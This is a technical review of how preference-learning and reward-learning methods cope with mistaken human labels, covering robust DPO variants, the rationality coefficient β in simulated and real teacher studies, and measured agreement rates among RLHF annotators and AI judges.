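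The robust loss recovered everything the flips had destroyed in the film review experiment, but only a bit more than a third here. Real preferences often have no definite winner, so the loss has less to recover and can exaggerate preferences more.

"No added flips" doesn't mean no mistakes either. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the share of wrong or ambiguous preferences in such datasets at 20–40%. Suppose 20% of the original labels are wrong. If a researcher flips 40% of all labels at random, some of the flips repair existing mistakes, and the total share of wrong labels becomes

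$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.44.$$

Flipping 20% of the labels would give an error rate of 0.32. A researcher who sets $\varepsilon$ to the share they flipped therefore overestimates the annotators' reliability, even though the experiment seems to supply the true error rate. If the cited range also applies to Anthropic's dialogue data, the assumed rate of 0.1 that worked best for Chowdhury and colleagues also overestimated those annotators' reliability.

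ROPO itself works more like the image methods. It has no assumed flip rate in its loss. Instead it limits the influence of any label that the model strongly disagrees with. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, the strength of the update is proportional to

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,(1-p)(1+\alpha p),$$

with $\alpha$ set to 14 in the main experiments. The update is strongest, at 1.00, when the model is nearly undecided, and falls to 0.54 when $p$ is 0.1 and to 0.28 when $p$ is 0.01. Ordinary and robust DPO do the reverse and push hardest on such labels.

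Between rounds of training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. To avoid losing their prompts, it has the model write new answers to them, treats the original answers as better than the new ones, and adds the most plausible of the resulting pairs to the training data.

Liang and colleagues call the discarding step the most effective part of the method, but their own breakdown, for Mistral on one dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, suggests that the new loss mattered more. The new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Discarding added another 1.7 points, and the new pairs took away 0.4. Robustness to the added flips cannot explain all of ROPO's lead over ordinary DPO, because ROPO was already almost ten points ahead before any labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues attribute that earlier lead to mistakes already in the data. The extra pairs,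 which ordinary DPO did not have, may also have helped on some datasets.

Discarding flipped labels is harder with preferences than with images. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A 60% of the time, and 30% of labels are flipped. Ordinary DPO should end up giving A a probability of 0.54, so a label for A looks only slightly more plausible than a label for B. Liang and colleagues prove that the losses are guaranteed to separate the two labels only once the model's probabilities are within four points of their final values. In their summarization data, flipped labels made up about 34% of the pairs with the highest ordinary DPO loss and 60% of those with the highest ROPO loss, so 40% of the pairs that ROPO would discard had labels that were not flipped.

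Choosing what share of the data to discard again requires an assumption about the annotators. Liang and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that 20% or 30% could give better results than 10%. They recommend 20% because a higher share risks throwing away good data, but acknowledge that any fixed share may be too high or too low for a new dataset. Their results agree with the image experiments, in which discarding slightly too much was usually better than discarding too little.

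Mistakes can also do more damage the longer a model trains on them. On the summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral's win rate with ordinary DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. With ROPO, it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. A developer who isn't sure how reliable the annotators are can limit the damage when using ordinary DPO by stopping training early.

### Preparing for a range of errors

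A developer who doesn't trust any single flip rate can train for the worst case within a range. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a method of this kind called DPO-PRO. It starts with an estimate $q$ of how often people prefer A to B, which could come from several annotators' votes or from an AI judge. It then assumes that the true figure $p$ satisfies

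$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q),$$

where the developer chooses $\rho$ to reflect how far the estimate might be off. At each step, the model trains on whichever value in that range is worst for its current prediction. If it currently favours A, that value is

$$\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

or zero if this is negative. If it currently favours B, the minus becomes a plus, with an upper limit of 1.

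When $\rho = 0.1$ and the recorded preference for A is 74%, the range runs from 60% to 88%, and the model settles at 60%. When the recorded preference is 60%, the range runs from about 45% to 75%. Training then pushes the model back if it leans towards either A or B, so it stays undecided. The same happens for every recorded preference between 35% and 65%.

Distrusting the annotators therefore makes DPO-PRO less confident, as it does with label smoothing. But smoothing weakens a unanimous preference more than any other, whereas DPO-PRO leaves it unchanged, because $q(1-q)$ is zero when $q$ is 1. If each pair has only one vote, every preference looks unanimous and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. It then gives no protection in the datasets with the least evidence about their annotators, unless the developer smooths the labels first, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

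Kim and colleagues ran their experiment on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 preference pairs. They treated the probabilities from an existing reward model as the truth and shifted each one as if labels had been flipped at a fixed rate. A 20% flip rate, for example, turns a true preference of 90% into 74%, as in the earlier example. The training methods were given the shifted probabilities but not the flip rate. Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO was more robust to this noise than ordinary DPO and earlier worst-case methods.

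DPO-PRO can't have achieved this by recovering the true preferences, because it moves the example's 0.74 down to 0.60, further from the true 0.90. It more likely helps by limiting how much the model learns from close comparisons, where ordinary training might turn a slight preference into a strong one. Underestimating annotators can therefore help by making training more cautious, even where it makes the estimated preferences less accurate. The same caution may make a method do worse than ordinary training when the annotators are good.

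### Mistakes that depend on the example

Nearly all these experiments flip labels regardless of the item. Real annotators make more mistakes on some items than on others, and this changes how well each method works.

Lyu and Tsang ran one test that comes closer to this. They used CIFAR labels produced by other neural networks, and 32–38% of the images were labelled wrongly. A network's mistakes depend on the picture, since it is more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a lorry. The table compares ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with the version of their method that assumes a certain share of the labels are wrong.

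| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Discarding suspect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 72.3 | 83.2 |
| First network | 32% | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Second network | 38% | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Third network | 34% | 68.8 | 68.4 |

On CIFAR-10, discarding gained 11 points against random mistakes but nothing against the networks' mistakes, even though fewer labels were wrong in the second case. On CIFAR-100, it still gained between four and seven points against the networks' mistakes. The method can therefore help with such mistakes, but on CIFAR-10 the random flips made it look much more effective than it was.

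The likely reason is that a random flip often puts an absurd label on an obvious picture. The network gives that label a low probability, so the loss is high and the method drops the label. When a mistake comes from an ambiguous picture, the network may well make the same mistake. The loss is then low, and the method keeps the wrong label while dropping correct labels on difficult pictures.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether the mistakes are spread across many classes or concentrated in one. On MNIST, an existing loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels reached 92.5% accuracy when half the labels were wrong and the mistakes were symmetric, meaning spread evenly across the other digits. It reached 72.3% when only 35% were wrong but each digit's mistakes all went to one similar digit. The correct label is nine times as common as any particular wrong one in the first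 case, but less than twice as common in the second. Preferences between two answers are always like the second case because there is only one wrong answer to choose, so success against symmetric mistakes in image labels is little evidence that a method can handle mistaken preferences.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained networks to locate eyes, noses and mouths in photographs of faces. With ordinary training, the networks' predictions still explained 66% of the variation in the true positions when they replaced 40% of the training coordinates with random numbers, but only 19% when they reversed the sign of 40% instead. If the coordinates are centred on zero, random replacements average out to zero and shrink the predictions to about 60% of their proper size. Reversed coordinates also cancel an equal number of correct ones, which shrinks the predictions to about 20%.

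For loss correction, random flips hide a different problem. Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and each has a definite right answer. Annotators get 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones wrong, so their average flip rate is 20%. A developer who knows this average and corrects for it gets a target of

$$\frac{0.95-0.20}{0.60} = 1.25$$

on the easy comparisons and 0.75 on the hard ones, when both should be 1. The developer has underestimated the annotators on the easy comparisons, where the unbiased loss now pushes the scores up without end, and overestimated them on the hard ones. If a researcher tested the same correction by flipping 20% of all labels at random, both targets would come out at exactly 1.

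Repeated rounds of training widen the gap between the effects of random errors and consistent bias. Some developers collect new preferences after each round and continue training from the latest model. Kim and colleagues point out that this keeps the prompts and answers up to date but doesn't remove disagreement or inconsistency among the people who judge them. Over 25 rounds, independent errors of the same typical size would push the model about five times as far as one round's errors do, while a bias that annotators show in every round, such as a preference for confident answers, could push it 25 times as far.

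## Experiments with simulated and real human teachers

Random flips are a crude imitation of human error, because the mistakes people make when they demonstrate a task or compare two attempts at it depend on the task, the controls and their own habits. Other experiments therefore use a teacher, usually simulated, with a known goal and a known way of falling short of it. The learner has to infer the goal while holding a wrong view of the teacher. In most of these experiments, overrating the teacher does more harm than underrating them. The main exception is when the learner chooses its own questions.

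### One thousand candidate goals

Ghosal and colleagues used 10-by-10 grids in which each square has one of four colours and the bottom-right square is the finish. A goal gives each colour a reward, and the learner considers 1,000 such goals. The four rewards, taken as a vector, always have length 1, so the learner can't account for a mistake by shrinking the reward. Some other learners can, and this makes a wrong β harmless for them.

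Simulated teachers gave demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals. For a stop signal, the teacher saw the robot's planned path and chose the point where it should halt. One learner assumed by default that β was 1, and another knew the true β. A third fitted β by first watching the teacher pursue four known goals, with five pieces of feedback on each. All three then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown goal and planned the best route for their average estimate of the reward. The score was a scaled form of regret,

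$$1-\frac{R_{\text{learned}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

which is 0 if the route is as good as one planned with the true goal, and 1 if it is no better than wandering at random.

The default learner did much worse than the other two when it greatly overestimated β, the teacher's reliability. In those cases, the fitted learner nearly matched the one given the true β. When the default learner underestimated β, all three did about equally well.

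Underestimating β did, however, increase a second measure of error, the squared distance between the learned and true rewards. Ghosal and colleagues point out that quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The error probably also grew because a learner that trusts feedback less spreads its belief over more goals, and averaging different vectors of length 1 gives a shorter vector. The shorter vector leads to the same route unless the robot must also weigh the reward against a fixed penalty, such as one for battery use.

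### Short-sighted, extreme-focused and optimistic teachers

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated teachers with systematic biases. Short-sighted teachers cared too little about later rewards, extreme-focused ones gave too much weight to the best moment of a route, and optimistic ones overrated the chance of good outcomes. All of them chose noisily, with a β of 1, based on their distorted view of the options.

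For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret with short-sighted and extreme-focused teachers but not with optimistic ones. When a teacher was both short-sighted and extreme-focused, regret averaged 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the improvement from fitting β is suggestive, and the further improvement from knowing the biases could easily be chance. For short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought results closer to those with a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. A lower β seems to help because the learner treats some of the bias as noise and draws weaker conclusions from the biased behavior.

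This didn't work for optimists, partly because the best-fitting β varied from goal to goal, so a value fitted on known goals was a poor guide to the next one. A close fit didn't guarantee success either, because the formula described extremely short-sighted teachers well but about equally well under every candidate goal, so the learner couldn't tell which goal was right.

*Human irrationality* reports that a learner can do worse by treating a biased teacher as merely noisy than by ignoring the teacher. Its main tests used 20 small random decision problems with 64 candidate rewards. The learner either knew the teacher's bias or treated the teacher as merely noisy, with a β of 10, and was scored by its log loss on the true reward. A learner that ignores the teacher and spreads its belief evenly over the candidates has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16. Treating a biased teacher as noisy could produce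 a higher loss than this.

Setting β to 10 probably accounts for some of the learner's high loss. With β near zero, the loss would have stayed close to 4.16, but a high β makes the learner overconfident, which log loss penalizes severely. Ghosal's regret measure depends only on the route, not on the learner's confidence. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since the noisy-choice formula can approximate some biases tolerably when β is modest but is dangerous when β is high.

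A learner that knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength often still did better than one that treated the teacher's errors as random noise. In one test, the learner did better even though it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. It assumed that the teacher discounted the future steeply, but the teacher planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

Bias can also make a teacher more informative, at least to a learner that knows about the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the goal was. A learner that knew this planning horizon ended with a log loss of 1.38, about the same as guessing uniformly among the goals (ln 4), so it had learned almost nothing. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.69, because that driver would leave the road to overtake if they cared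 enough about speed.

### When the learner chooses its questions

A learner that can ask for either a demonstration or a comparison needs to know which would be more informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning, but its learner treated every answer as free of error. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative when β was low, even if the person was equally reliable at both. Someone who demonstrates almost at random has many uninformative actions to choose from, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, and the difference between them reveals a lot about the goal.

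This means underestimation can do harm that it wouldn't do if the learner simply took the feedback it got. In the main test, the simulated teacher's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner the correct values for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. Correct values were particularly important for choosing questions. They mattered less for interpreting answers, because a learner that asked for comparisons with the wrong values was then underestimating the teacher, which does little harm at that stage.

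A rough calculation shows how bad the choice can be. Suppose a comparison helps decide between two equally likely goals that rank the options in opposite order, with a gap of one unit, and a demonstration amounts to five such choices about five separate matters. These are the expected amounts of information:

| Question | What the learner expects with β = 1 for both | What it gets with the true values |
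|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| One demonstration | 0.80 bits | 0.01 bits |

The learner asks for demonstrations and gets almost nothing from them. In this example it underrates comparisons and overrates demonstrations, and correcting either mistake would make it switch to comparisons. With the right β for comparisons, it would expect 1.00 bits from a comparison and 0.80 from a demonstration. With the right β for demonstrations, it would expect 0.16 bits from a comparison and 0.01 from a demonstration. The default learner in the experiment also makes both mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from underrating comparisons.

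But underestimation can do harm on its own. If the teacher's β for demonstrations really were 1, the learner in the table would keep asking for feedback that gives 0.80 bits when it could get 1.00. The reverse can also happen. In a small worked example from Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons once β reaches about 1. A learner that cautiously assumes a β of 0.5 for every type of feedback, when the true value is 3, would ask for comparisons although demonstrations would give it more information.

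They also tried a default β of 10, which overestimated the reliability of every kind of feedback. When demonstrations were the most reliable kind, the learner mostly asked for them anyway, so the larger loss came from trusting the answers too much. When comparisons were the most reliable, the errors did harm both in choosing questions and in interpreting answers. It is therefore reasonable to err toward a low β when interpreting answers. But when choosing questions, the learner mainly needs to rank the kinds of feedback correctly, and lowering every β as a precaution can change that ranking.

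### Seven people with arrow keys

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58, using the same kind of grid. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals shown on the screen. The researchers fitted β on four of the goals and tested the learner on the fifth, for 35 trials in all.

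Fitting β gave better results than assuming β = 1 when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), and especially when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant when the learner used only comparisons (p = 0.34). People were close to perfect at comparisons, so assuming β = 1 probably underestimated their reliability, and this result fits the claim that underestimation does little harm. But a study this small could easily miss a moderate loss.

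The low p-values may also overstate the evidence. The published error bars treat the 35 trials as independent although they come from seven people, and the significance tests may do the same. The study supports measuring β, but it did not compare a β that was too high with one that was too low by the same factor, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes from the simulations.

### Calibration with known goals

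The researchers could fit β because they had told people which goal to pursue. For comparisons, the method is to find the β that maximizes

$$\sum_i \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta_i}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the known reward of the option the person chose minus that of the option they rejected. If someone judges 20 pairs that differ by one point and gets 15 right, the estimate is ln(15/5), or 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.5. If they get all 20 right, the estimate is infinite, the same problem that perfect scores cause with gold questions. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless report average errors of only about 0.05 for their simulated teachers.

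Calibrating β outside the laboratory requires persuading people to adopt a goal that isn't theirs and pursue it as carefully, or as carelessly, as their own. Ghosal and colleagues call their procedure a deliberate simplification. They cite earlier success with a driving simulator but expect calibration to be difficult in other settings. The practice task also has to be as hard as the real one, because a β fitted on easy, unhurried comparisons will be too high for someone who later has to judge long answers in a hurry.

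β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a β of 1.1 per point in a game can't be carried over to essays, where nobody can write down the true reward. Fitting β and the reward together from ordinary feedback would avoid the need for an artificial goal, but choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is an example of current practice in robotics. Its robot first watches ordinary demonstrations and later asks for extra ones that focus on a particular feature of the task. The method assumes that people attend to different features in the two rounds, so it gives each round its own set of rationality coefficients, one per feature. The researchers choose a low and a high value for these coefficients by testing on simulated human feedback. Separate coefficients are more realistic than a single β, but the accuracy of the chosen values depends on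 how closely the simulated feedback matches that of real people.

### A robot arm that people couldn't fully control

Jonnavittula and Losey tested a different misjudgement, about what the teacher can do. In each of four simulated tasks, they gave the teacher a specific handicap. The teacher steering around lava could see only a short distance. The teachers balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft couldn't change their input quickly, and the teacher guiding three race cars could control only one at a time.

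A standard learner assumed that the teacher could have produced any movement. A second learner compared each demonstration only with randomly disturbed versions of it. Jonnavittula and Losey's method added versions with fewer or steadier commands, because these should be easier to produce. Compared with an ideal learner that knew the teacher's real options, the standard learner was too confident, and the other two were too cautious. Their propositions predict this pattern for perfect teachers, and it also appeared with noisy ones.

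Ten university students then used a two-axis joystick to teach a robot arm with seven joints. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. They couldn't rotate the gripper when dropping rubbish into a bin, the arm jittered randomly when they stacked a marker, and moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup when they carried coffee. The standard learner copied the flawed demonstrations. The new method estimated the intended reward more accurately and had lower regret, and the students rated it higher on a seven-point survey on topics such as trust and whether they would use it again (p < 0.01).

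The learner that used only random disturbances also underestimated what people could do, yet it did worse than the new method, so underestimation wasn't enough by itself. The alternatives the robot imagines also have to be worse in a way the person cares about, such as spilling more coffee.

The study was also designed so that no participant could do what they wanted. The method treats a demonstration as roughly the best the person can manage, so it might misread a skilled user who deliberately tilts the cup to pour. Because the study had no such users, it measured the benefit to people when a robot stops overrating them but not the harm of underrating them.

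### Assuming that people teach on purpose

A learner can also overestimate how deliberately someone chooses which kind of feedback to give. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* considers a robot near lava that a person can either correct or switch off. If the person switches it off instead of correcting it, the robot can infer that no correction would have been good enough, perhaps because every possible correction led through lava. But the person may have used the switch only because it was closer.

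The paper gives this choice between kinds of feedback its own rationality coefficient, and tests true values of 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 against assumed values from 0 to 10. When people picked the kind of feedback at random (a true value of 0), treating their choice as deliberate distorted the robot's beliefs and caused high regret. At the other true values, a wrong assumed value changed the robot's beliefs very little. The paper therefore recommends not treating the choice as deliberate for people who choose their kind of feedback badly.

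Oddly, the true value didn't always give the lowest regret. One reason may be that the paper measures average regret over every reward the robot considers possible, rather than the regret of the one plan it would carry out, and such an average can favour overconfidence.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a robot should assume that a person is teaching or just doing the task. In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but not whether walking on grass is. If grass is allowed, someone who is just trying to get somewhere takes each route half the time, while someone who is teaching takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts out undecided and sees a person take the pavement should put the chance that grass is allowed at one third if the person was just walking, and at zero if they were teaching. So if grass is allowed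 and the person was just walking, a robot that assumes teaching will wrongly conclude from a single walk on the pavement that grass is forbidden.

They call a person who simply does the task literal and one who teaches pedagogic, and use the same words for robots that assume one or the other. With $U(\text{human}, \text{robot})$ for the result that the pair achieves together, they prove that

$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \ge U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{ped}).$$

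The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a person who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't try.

The literal robot has the better worst case in the ranking, but that doesn't prove that wrongly assuming that the person is literal loses less accuracy than wrongly assuming that they are teaching. Suppose the four accuracies, in order, are 95%, 70%, 65% and 60%. The first mistake then loses 25 points, and the second loses only 5. The literal robot still scores higher in the mismatched pairs, 70% to 60%, because it is paired with the more helpful human.

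The data are more persuasive than the theorem. Milli and Dragan reused an experiment in which 60 online participants moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, which made eight possible goals. In half of the conditions, participants only had to score points, while in the others they were also paid for what a learner would score after watching them. As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who were just scoring points. But with people who were trying to teach, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly.

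Variation among people may explain part of the result, but not all of it. The teacher model fit only 70.0% of people in the teaching condition better than the literal model did. In simulations where 30% of the teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real people must have departed from the teacher model in other ways too.

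Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, a mixture of the two kinds of behaviour, didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions of behaviour can lead to worse inferences about goals. One model assigns the example's nine demonstrations four times the probability that another does. Yet when the models are used to infer the goals from the demonstrations, the first gives the correct set of goals a probability of 0.125, and the second gives it 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure, which would reverse the result.) The second model is far off on how common one action is, but only people with one of the goals take that action, so the error doesn't affect the inference. It does better on the one action that people with either goal might take.

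This is also a problem for calibration, because the usual method is to choose the β that best predicts behaviour. If the person is biased and not just noisy, that β may not be the one that best recovers their goal.

### Newer tests and language models

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains the closest recent replication. It used four simulated teachers, from random to optimal, and tried all four values of β on each, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. Slightly underestimating β was generally better than overestimating it. This agrees with Ghosal's result, which came from a different research group and used a different algorithm.

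An exact Bayesian learner with the right prior can't expect to improve its log loss by deliberately underestimating β. Doing so still helped when there were few demonstrations, probably because of the method's approximations or because the score is the probability given to the best action. The paper also draws its gridworld rewards from the same distribution that the learner uses as its prior. A low β makes the learner rely more on that prior, which is safer in the gridworld than with a real person whose tastes nobody knows in advance.

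Work on language models has begun to vary β, but mostly to give some comparisons more weight than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice, and then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where $k$ and $\theta$ control how sharply β falls as suspicion rises. The tests used two sets of questions designed to provoke known biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 30,000. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the sound one. Models trained with the adjusted β were less likely to prefer biased answers, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

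Lowering β equally for every comparison couldn't have achieved this. With three biased labels for each sound one, the reward model will favour the sound answer only if the average β of the sound labels is more than three times that of the biased ones. Suppose $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$. If the judge gives biased choices a $D$ of 0.9 and sound ones 0.1, their β values are 0.12 and 0.88, a ratio of about 7, which is enough. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the values are 0.38 and 0.62, a ratio of only about 1.6, and the reward model still favours the biased answer.

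So the developer no longer has to assume that the annotators are reliable, but does have to assume that the judge can tell the sound answer from the biased one better than they can. For the larger dataset, the researchers also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those biases.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates annotators' rationality from real conversations instead. It uses PRISM, a public dataset, to jointly fit a reward model and the differences in β between groups of people. People who were more fluent in English had a slightly higher β, and the difference was statistically significant. The comparison assumes that all groups want the same things from a chatbot. If less fluent speakers prefer simpler answers,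 for example, a shared reward model could treat that preference as unreliability and give their choices too little weight.

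## Measurements of how accurate human annotators are

In the experiments with simulated teachers, researchers knew the true goal and could count the mistakes. Developers who collect preferences between chatbot answers have no correct answers to check against, so they usually report how often two people choose the same answer, which is typically 60–77% of the time. Under simple assumptions, that level of agreement implies that annotators are right about 72–87% of the time, but the assumptions can fail, and the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

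### What early pipelines measured and assumed

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* makes an unusually explicit allowance for annotator error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The researchers included it because they expected people to make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one video clip is far better than the other. They did not measure the 10% figure, but it was a sensible assumption, since contractors took only three to five seconds per comparison.

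The 10% allowance reduces the effect of a surprising label. Suppose the reward model scores one clip six points above another and the person picks the lower-scoring one. That label pulls the two scores together with a strength of almost 1 in ordinary training, but only 0.04 with the allowance, because a slip is then the more likely explanation.

Three later projects left this allowance out. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They kept only labelers who reached a minimum speed and agreed with the researchers often enough. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4). Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Most comparisons had only one label.

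OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who hadn't taken the test and whose labels weren't used for training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure for Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The researchers had chosen workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by testing their labels. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers that contained dead links.

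All three projects treated the difference between two reward scores as the log-odds of the human's choice, with no separate term for accidental errors. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Liu and colleagues still presented this log-odds loss as standard in 2026.

### From agreement to accuracy

For two annotators who make independent errors and are each right with probability $p$, the earlier formula for the agreement rate $a$ on a two-way choice becomes

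$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

As before, this assumes that both people are better than chance.

| People compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary labelers | 72% | 83% |
| OpenAI's researchers, on summaries | 73% | 84% |
| InstructGPT's training labelers | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT's separate group | 77.3% | 87% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% |

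Accuracy is higher than agreement because either person's mistake can cause a disagreement. The estimate in the last row is the least certain, since researchers and crowdworkers may not be equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only 66% of the time.

Many papers report kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement $c$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

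When the two answers are equally common, $c$ is one half and $\kappa$ equals $(2p-1)^2$, so a kappa of 0.36 implies an accuracy of 80%. The correction matters when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who ignore the question and each say yes 77% of the time will agree on 65% of items.

### Shared mistakes, uneven difficulty and taste

Shared errors make the implied accuracy too high. Suppose two annotators both get the same 10% of items wrong and make independent errors on a ninth of the rest. Each is 80% accurate, but they agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%.

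Uneven difficulty has the same effect, even if annotators share no bias. If they are perfect on half the items and guess on the other half, they are right 75% of the time. They also agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 85%.

Legitimate disagreement makes the estimate too low. Two people who never make a mistake by their own standards, but want different things in 27% of comparisons, will agree 73% of the time. The formula puts them at 84% when each is a perfect guide to their own wishes. (Each is still an imperfect guide to the other's, which matters if one chatbot has to serve both.)

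The summarization data allow a rough test of the simple model. Taking the majority label of three labelers raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have risen to 78% if every item were equally hard and all errors were independent, but to only 73% if half the items were pure guesswork. The actual gain is closer to the first prediction, so it seems that extra votes could fix many of the errors. However, the test can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers shared.

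The researchers also agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed details that one had missed, or one may have deferred to the other. Under the formula, 95% agreement would imply 97% accuracy, but the formula assumes independent judgements, and judgements reached together are not independent.

Some disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The implied accuracy rises from 74% to 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety, probably because workers no longer had to decide how much helpfulness to trade for safety. A developer who took the 61.7% as a measure of carelessness would have underestimated these workers' reliability.

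When the same person makes a choice twice, differences in taste between people can't explain a change in their choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 choices and picked the same answer 68% of the time. If their errors in the two sessions were independent, each choice matched the person's settled preference about 80% of the time. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least five percentage points, and switching to "about the same" seems to have counted as a change. Even so, the result suggests that people with the same tastes can still disagree often.

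### Experts and AI judges

Recent studies often use experts, but their agreement rates are no higher. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare AI work with human work from their own occupations. They agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one chose a tie and the other didn't. Hiring experts therefore doesn't guarantee consistent labels, though expertise may still help, since these tasks were much harder to judge than a short summary.

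*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 83%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap to that bound.

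The rate at which annotators agree with each other is too low a ceiling for a model's agreement with them. If experts are right 83% of the time, a perfect model would match one expert's label 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. The ceiling is also too low when experts disagree as a matter of taste. If 80% of experts prefer report A, two experts chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that picks A agrees with 80% of them. A developer who uses agreement between annotators as a ceiling may stop improving a model too early.

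Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a possible verdict. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs.

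Jha argues that this challenges the idea that annotators are noisy instruments measuring the same thing. But noise alone could produce a similar figure. If all four people were 82% accurate and erred independently, a unanimous pair would be wrong about 5% of the time, and two unanimous pairs would contradict each other about 9% of the time (ignoring ties). Experts and crowdworkers may well have different standards, but the 9.2% figure doesn't establish that they do.

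AI judges now do much of the annotation, and developers usually validate them by measuring how often they agree with people. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, the best combination of AI methods reached 67.4% agreement, compared with 67.0% for human annotators. In GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other.

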